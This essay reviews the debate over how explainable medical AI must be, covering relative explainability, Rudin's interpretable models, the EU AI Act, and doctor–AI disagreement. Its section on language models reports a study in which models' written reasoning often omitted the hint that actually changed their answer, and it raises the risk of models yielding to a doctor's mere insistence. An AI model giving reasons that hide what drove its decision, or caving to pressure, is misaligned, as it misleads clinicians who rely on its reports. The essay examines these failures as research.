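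Reliable performance may also be the wrong kind of justification for some decisions. Kempt and colleagues cite Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, as an introduction to "this kind of epistemic and moral justification in AI". Smart and colleagues accept only the epistemic justification. An expert birdwatcher can be justified in naming a bird without being able to say how she recognised it, and they think the same is true of a reliable image classifier. But even this kind of reliability has limits. Dragonflies find water by the way it polarises light, which works well until they land in a pool of oil and get stuck. Smart and colleagues therefore want people to keep checking whether a model still suits the population it serves, whereas Kempt and colleagues concentrate on AI's first entry into clinical use.

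On the moral side, they hold that people must be able to contest a decision that seriously affects them, and that someone must answer for it. Nobody can argue with a black box, so they want a "wrapper" of human procedures around it. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Patients are usually better able to contest a decision than defendants, since they can refuse a treatment or ask for a second opinion. However, a patient whom a program wrongly clears has no reason to ask for one. Kempt and colleagues keep a doctor in the process, which is part of such a wrapper, but they describe no procedure for challenging a result.

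### Two meanings of interpretability

Kempt and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin as having taken a similar position in favour of interpretability over explainability, but she meant something close to the opposite by "interpretability". *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) defines an interpretable model as one whose form its developers have restricted so that people can use or follow it, for example by keeping it to a few rules. Rudin wants developers to build such models for high-stakes decisions instead of building black boxes and explaining them afterwards, so she is arguing against even a certified black box with a clear package insert.

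She also criticizes the heat maps that Kempt and colleagues would allow as part of certification. In one of her examples, the map showing why a picture might contain a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map showing why it might contain a flute. A heat map shows which parts of the picture the network uses, but not how it uses them. If a separate explanatory model matches the black box's output 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the user cannot tell which.

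Rudin also points out that COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who doesn't know what the score already includes cannot tell how far to adjust it. A doctor has the same problem when she knows something about a patient but cannot tell whether the program has already counted it. Error rates will not help her, though a list of the program's inputs would help somewhat.

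Rudin denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data, and understanding the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions. She acknowledges that interpretability is harder to define for images, where deep learning has brought large gains, so her argument is weakest for the scan-reading programs at the centre of the medical dispute. For programs that use patient records, her argument poses a problem for relative explainability. If a simple model does as well as an opaque one, it is also one of the available alternatives, and a regulator who compares the opaque model only with doctors will miss it.

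Whether output is interpretable also depends on who reads it. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers led from the University of Copenhagen interviewed 13 clinicians at hospital centres in Austria, Italy and Germany about a program being developed to detect the early stages of cachexia, a dangerous wasting of the body, in lung cancer patients. The interviewers showed each clinician an explanation for an imaginary patient. The explanation listed measurements of organs, muscle and fat taken from scans, and used SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each input contributed to a result.

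Seven of the 13 doctors interviewed considered an explanation essential, and four called it nice to have. One wanted it so that she could check whether she had entered the wrong weight for a patient. Seven said they were familiar with the measurements on the list, five were partly familiar and one was not. But ten said they could not use the explanation to judge whether the program was right, and only two said they could. Both were specialists in nuclear medicine, who work with such scans but do not treat these patients and would not have to explain the result to them.

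The researchers do not cite the 2022 paper. They used a convenience sample of clinicians and tested only one display, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The interviews still expose a weakness in how Kempt and colleagues describe interpretability. They write that doctors and patients who are "satisfied with the information given" should feel confident in deciding, provided the information lets them assess risks and benefits. Several clinicians who said they were familiar with the measurements knew little more than the names. People can be satisfied with information they cannot use, so developers would have to test whether the information improves decisions.

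### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes AI in medical devices as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess the device. Article 13 requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers", such as hospitals, "to interpret a system's output". The developer must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where applicable, information for explaining its output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly. In their review of the ethical literature, Freyer and colleagues read the Act more strictly than its wording supports, as requiring medical AI either to be explainable by design or to use post-hoc methods. Of the 44 papers they reviewed, 27 reject a general requirement of that kind.

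A well-tested black box with good instructions could plausibly satisfy both articles, so their requirements are closer to certifiability and interpretability than to a demand for explanation. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to disregard or override the output. If hospitals honour this, doctors will have the option that Kempt and colleagues thought they lacked, although they may still feel pressure to follow the program.

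Article 86 of the Act gives people the right to ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision that significantly affected them. But the right covers only the uses listed in one annex, which include emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare. It doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so a patient whose scan a program misread would usually have to rely on other laws.

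The Act as adopted in 2024 applies the duties in Articles 13 and 14 to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest. Under either schedule, the duties did not yet bind diagnostic programs in December 2026.

### Approval without explanation

Freyer and colleagues count Da Silva among those who ask for evidence of clinical performance instead of explanation. In 2023, Da Silva responded to the political objection that institutions owe people reasons for decisions that affect their vital interests, and so may not use AI they cannot explain. Da Silva replies that an institution can give good reasons for allowing a program without being able to say how it works. Ethics boards, clinical trials, device regulators, funding bodies and professional guidelines all provide such reasons, which people can challenge.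 The same institutions already justify the use of lithium, whose mechanism is not fully understood. Da Silva limits the defence to "at least lower risk" programs and admits that current reviews often accept weak evidence, but thinks the remedy is better reviews, including stricter testing before approval for programs that go on learning, and regular outside audits afterwards.

Da Silva imagines a program that has long performed well across varied groups of patients and settings, and following it leads to better health than following the average doctor did. If a SHAP analysis then gave a bizarre account of which inputs matter, Da Silva would investigate further but keep the program in use.

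Cinà and colleagues agree that explanation cannot replace trials, but they object to treating the two as alternatives. They argue that developers should use explanations to weed out implausible models before testing them on people, because trials are slow and expensive and their participants often differ from the patients doctors later treat. They also want explanations to help clinicians after approval. If a doctor sees that a program treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless, she has a reason to distrust that prediction. They fear that without explanations clinicians will merely carry out what machines recommend, a loss of control that validation alone cannot prevent.

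The two sides partly agree. Da Silva accepts explanation methods as part of an audit. Cinà and colleagues think the methods may not be mature enough for a strict legal requirement, and they accept that a program for reconstructing images might not need any. They disagree mainly about whether the clinician needs an explanation when she uses the program. In the cachexia interviews, only two of the 13 clinicians thought they could check the program's result, which counts against relying on clinicians to catch its mistakes. Cinà and colleagues might answer that explanations work best when the inputs have an obvious clinical meaning, such as a patient's blood glucose, and that most doctors rarely deal with organ measurements taken from scans. The interviews did not test an explanation of that simpler kind. For now, repeated testing seems a better safeguard than asking doctors to spot errors from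 explanations, but it protects patients only if someone does it, and the published record on FDA-cleared devices is not encouraging.

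## Are doctors and AI comparable? Replies and later work, 2022 to 2026

Relative explainability assumes that a doctor's diagnosis and a program's are similar enough for one to set the standard for the other. Much of the later work relevant to this assumption does not respond directly to the 2022 paper. Meanwhile, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel were working out what should happen when a doctor and a program disagree, and in that work they stressed how different the two are.

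### When doctor and program disagree

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, consider using AI instead of a colleague for a second opinion. When two doctors disagree, each can ask for the other's reasons, and one may persuade the other. A diagnostic program does not respond to arguments. If the doctor could adjust its settings, she might keep changing them until its diagnosis matched hers, which would defeat the purpose of asking. She therefore has to either accept a diagnosis she cannot confirm or reject one without being able to say what is wrong with it, and she is responsible for the result in both cases.

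Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". If the program confirms the doctor's diagnosis, nothing more needs to happen, but if it contradicts her, a second doctor has to give an opinion. They compare the program to a colleague with an excellent record who sends in a dissenting diagnosis and dies before anyone can discuss it with him. The first doctor may not simply adopt his diagnosis, they say, because he can no longer answer for it. This seems too strict, since she would be the one answering for it, and his record gives her a good reason to take his diagnosis seriously.

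The rule is in some tension with the paper on relative explainability, which appeared four months later. The earlier paper distinguishes doctors from AI by their ability to give reasons, but the later one says that doctors often cannot fully explain their diagnoses. Both can be true, because a doctor who cannot say exactly how she reached a diagnosis may still be able to defend it against objections. The later paper leaves that ability out of its comparison between doctors and AI.

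One commentator questioned whether doctors exchange reasons when they request a second opinion. If a busy doctor mostly wants a trusted colleague's verdict, Kempt and Nagel are holding AI to a standard that ordinary second opinions don't meet. The 2022 paper makes the same kind of objection to absolute explainability. But a doctor can still ask a colleague for reasons when something looks wrong, and this matters most in disputed cases.

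Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object to the other half of the rule. Kempt and Nagel think a doctor has to justify herself when a second opinion contradicts her, but not when it confirms her view. Jongsma and Sand argue that the burden is the same in both cases. They have a point, because a program trained on images that doctors labelled may have learned to miss the same tumours doctors miss, and the rule would count its agreement as confirmation. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* argues more broadly that before deciding how to handle disagreements, we need to distinguish between types of them and consider what role the AI plays.

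Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, distinguish between types of conflict between doctors and AI. They imagine a doctor using AI to help detect breast cancer. With one patient, the conflict arises because the doctor has copied down the wrong treatment history. With another, the program malfunctions, misreading the images and reporting very late-stage cancer in a woman with no complaints. With a third, the doctor finds no cancer but the program reports an early stage, and she can see how it might have reached that result. Only the third case is a "meaningful disagreement", which requires output that the doctor can interpret. She may then overrule the program, but she must give reasons, as she would if she rejected a colleague's opinion. They are inconsistent about the burden this places on her, writing that their argument "does shift the burden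 of justification towards the physician" but describing it in their conclusion as "not shifting the burden of justification towards physicians".

This right to overrule the program is in tension with the premise that doctors cannot opt out of using AI, which the same three authors defended a month later. A doctor who can reject what the program reports still has a choice, even if she has no say over whether it runs.

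The premise fits better with another of their examples, radiomics, in which software analyses scans to extract measurements that doctors cannot get any other way. Here the doctor has no opinion of her own for the program to contradict, so a right to disagree is of little use to her.

### Places with too few doctors

The rule of disagreement works only if there is a second doctor to ask. Kempt and Nagel make an exception for places without doctors, where they think the need for care would outweigh the risk of misdiagnosis if laypeople could use the program. Kempt and colleagues, including Nils Freyer, develop a standard for such places in *Justice and the normative standards of explainability in healthcare*.

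They note that developers mostly build medical AI in places with plenty of specialists, to support them. In practice, people then expect it to be at least as explainable as a specialist's decisions. If this standard applied everywhere, it could keep a program away from patients who have no specialist, such as many people with diabetes in Thailand. Local relative explainability instead compares the program with the medical care available in a given place. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, who summarise the argument in their 2024 review, write that the adjusted standard would apply only until access to experts is equal.

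The authors recognise the danger of simply lowering standards for poorer regions. Their time limit offers some protection, though perhaps not much, because a government with a cheap program in its clinics has less reason to train specialists. Another argument against a lower standard is that a country can copy another country's software but not its specialists. If a more explainable program works just as well and costs no more, a shortage of doctors is no reason to give patients the opaque one.

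A shortage of doctors doesn't justify weaker testing either. Where no doctor sees the patient, a wrong result may go unnoticed, so the program needs stronger evidence of reliability than one that works alongside a specialist. Whoever introduced the program would also have to answer for its mistakes, because there is no doctor to do so, and the argument for explainability based on the doctor's responsibility no longer applies.

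### Explaining doctors by their surroundings

Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, denies that doctors and AI are equally opaque, though he does not cite the 2022 paper. He defends Floridi's principle of explicability against the objection that doctors would constantly violate it. Drawing on an argument by Uwe Peters, he replies that doctors absorb social norms as they gain expertise, and that these norms can be the reasons for a decision even if the doctor cannot state them. Other people can identify the norms by studying where the doctor works. People also shape AI, for example by labelling its training data, but Adams thinks its decisions lack a reliable connection to norms that people have reflected on and accepted.

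The Michigan hospital that overfilled its coronary care unit offers some support for this. Fear of lawsuits plausibly explains what its doctors did, and one can find that explanation without asking any of them to justify a decision about a particular patient. But it explains a pattern rather than an individual decision. If a radiologist misses a tumour that her profession's norms required her to look for, those norms do not explain why she missed it.

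People can sometimes explain patterns in AI by its surroundings too. Adams opens with the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk because of how hospitals had treated them. The difference between doctors and AI is therefore smaller than he suggests. Even if he is right, relative explainability still holds. His argument only raises the baseline AI has to match, because it implies that doctors are more explainable than Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel assumed.

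### Strange mistakes

A more serious difficulty is that doctors and AI make different mistakes. Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024), who do not cite Kempt, develop this point in *Percentages and reasons*. They imagine a program that is right in 95% of cases and a doctor who is right in 85%. The program's higher accuracy may not mean that she should follow it whenever the two disagree.

Suppose they each make 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses. The program makes 50 mistakes and the doctor makes 150. If we assume that they are both wrong in 20 cases, the results are as follows:

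| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 820 | 30 |
| Doctor wrong | 130 | 20 |

The doctor and the program disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 130 + 30 = 160 cases. The program is right in 130 of these, or about 81%. The doctor would do better by always following the program than by always trusting herself, and better still if she could identify the 30 cases where only the program is wrong.

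Herrmann and his co-authors argue that she usually can't. She knows when she is tired, when an image looks unusual, and when she is looking at a textbook case. She doesn't have the same sense of which cases are hard for the program. Image classifiers sometimes make bizarre mistakes with high stated probability, such as labelling a dragonfly a manhole cover at 99%. A new scanner might also cause the program to make errors even though the images look the same to her.

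There are exceptions. A doctor has good reason to overrule the program if her diagnosis depends on something she felt during a physical examination and she knows the program had no access to it. Experiments have also found that people can predict some of the mistakes image classifiers make. Herrmann and his co-authors doubt that this applies to medicine, because the participants could see what was in the pictures, while a doctor often consults a program because she is unsure.

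With the same figures, the rule of disagreement would require 160 second opinions and would miss the 20 cases in which the doctor and the program are both wrong. If the second doctor settles each dispute and is right in a share *q* of them, there are 20 + 160 × (1 − *q*) mistakes in total. Always following the program leads to 50 mistakes, so the rule does better only if *q* is above about 81%. If the second doctor were right in 85% of the disputes, the total would be 44. But the first doctor got most of these cases wrong, and a colleague with similar training may find them hard too. The rule makes it clear who is responsible, but it may lead to more wrong diagnoses.

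Explanations may not help her find the exceptions. If a heat map highlights tissue far from the suspected tumour, she can't tell from the map whether the program has made a strange mistake or found a sign of disease that nobody knew about. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that we should reconsider whether doctors must bear ultimate responsibility for diagnoses made with AI, and that manufacturers and health institutions might take on more of it. In their 2022 paper, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel keep the doctor responsible and ask how much explanation she needs. If no available explanation would let her catch the program's mistakes, it is unfair to hold her responsible for them, and the case for making AI more explainable than doctors needs a different justification.

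### Diagnoses without a known cause

Doctors also make diagnoses that they cannot fully explain. Blackman and Veerapen compare opaque AI with diagnoses of idiopathic illness, whose cause is unknown, and diagnoses by exclusion, which doctors reach by ruling out the alternatives. Patients consent to treatment based on such diagnoses. Blackman and Veerapen found no debate about whether this consent is valid, so they suspect a double standard.

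The comparison works for consent, since patients can choose between treatments without knowing what caused their illness. It works less well for checking a diagnosis. A doctor who calls an illness idiopathic can still say which findings led her to the diagnosis, and one who diagnoses by exclusion can list what she ruled out. With an opaque program, doctors may understand the cause of the disease well but cannot tell how the program reached its diagnosis.

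Blackman and Veerapen also argue that an explanation is never strictly necessary for a doctor choosing a treatment with AI. She can weigh the program's recommendation against any other information she has and explain her own decision, and if she has no other information, she cannot judge the program's explanation anyway. But in some cases an explanation leads her to information she did not have.

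Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor who plans one treatment while a program recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked, and changes her mind. She could have made the same decision by deferring to an opaque program, but she would have learned nothing that could help her next patient. Lim and his co-authors build on both papers about disagreement. They think transparency has to be weighed against other things, such as accuracy, and count an explanation as transparent only if it closely matches how the program works. Their example is more favourable to transparency than the heat map, because ethnicity is something a doctor can look up, whereas a patch of distant tissue may mean nothing to her.

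### Reasons why a decision is correct

In 2026 Savulescu and a different co-author argued that people need justification from AI rather than transparency, and that justification works at least as well for every purpose for which they want transparency. Transparency shows how a program reached its decision, while justification helps people understand why the decision is correct, if it is.

An explanation can accurately describe how a model made its prediction without explaining why the patient is likely to die. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited the patient. The visit influenced the prediction, but it did not cause the patient's poor outlook.

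Savulescu and his co-author imagine pairing an opaque program with a second one that generates arguments for the first one's decisions, using medical evidence and the patient's values. In one of their examples, a patient named Dave sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy food with his community. Chemotherapy might give him more years but would take that enjoyment away, so palliative care suits him better. A good argument for palliative care would include this reason whether or not it influenced the first program.

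This is close to what we ask of doctors, who justify a treatment by citing evidence and the patient's wishes, without tracing what happened in their brains, so it would make doctors and AI easier to compare. But the priest example shows why transparency is still needed. Someone who knows that the model relies on priests' visits can predict that it will fail if visiting habits change. A convincing medical argument from a second program would not reveal this. The people who test and maintain the program therefore need to know what it relies on, even if patients may need justifications most.

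People might also accept a bad argument because it sounds plausible. Savulescu and his co-author admit this, but reply that finding mistakes in someone else's argument is easier than constructing a sound one. That is probably true when the argument is about Dave's priorities, but less clear when it is about a scan that the doctor asked for help with because she could not read it.

### Language models that give reasons

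Kempt and Nagel wrote about programs that cannot respond to arguments. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give reasons for a diagnosis, answer objections and change their conclusions. This seems to remove the main difference Kempt and Nagel saw between a program and a colleague. Lim and colleagues suggest that a language model could be added to a diagnostic program so that doctors can discuss the program's recommendations.

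However, the reasons a language model gives can look sensible and still leave out what decided its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and looked at cases in which the hint had changed the model's choice. On average, the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and that of DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now outdated and the test did not involve patients, so the percentages are a poor guide to medical AI today.

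People also give unfaithful reasons, as Zerilli and colleagues pointed out, so by the standard of relative explainability such reasons don't by themselves disqualify a language model. A doctor can still check whether the model's reasons are sound and fit the patient's records, but she can't rely on them to reveal a bias. If a model gives too much weight to gender, gender may never appear in its stated reasons, and testers would have to change the patient's gender and see whether the diagnosis changes.

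A program that responds to arguments may also respond to bad ones. Kempt and Nagel worried that a doctor might adjust a program until it agreed with her, and a language model might agree if she simply insisted. Before hospitals use a language model for second opinions, they should test whether it changes its answer when the doctor's objection is right and keeps it when the objection is wrong.

### The debate as of 2024

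Ethicists were still divided in 2024. In their review, Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt counted 27 papers that reject a general requirement of explainability and 17 that support one. The division is less sharp than these figures suggest, because according to ten of the 27, the need for explanation may depend on circumstances such as the risks or the established standard of care.

The review does not count the 2022 paper on relative explainability, but its 27 include three other papers by Kempt: the two on disagreement and the one on local standards, which Freyer co-wrote. Without these three, the majority would still be 24 to 17.

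The review also loses some detail by sorting arguments into categories. It lists Adams as holding that accountability requires giving reasons, but he argues that an explanation other people find in a doctor's surroundings can be enough.

Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt suggest that research comparing how opaque doctors and AI are could resolve some of the disagreement. Such a study could ask doctors and AI systems to explain their diagnoses of the same patients, then change details of the cases to see whether the explanations match what actually affected the diagnoses.
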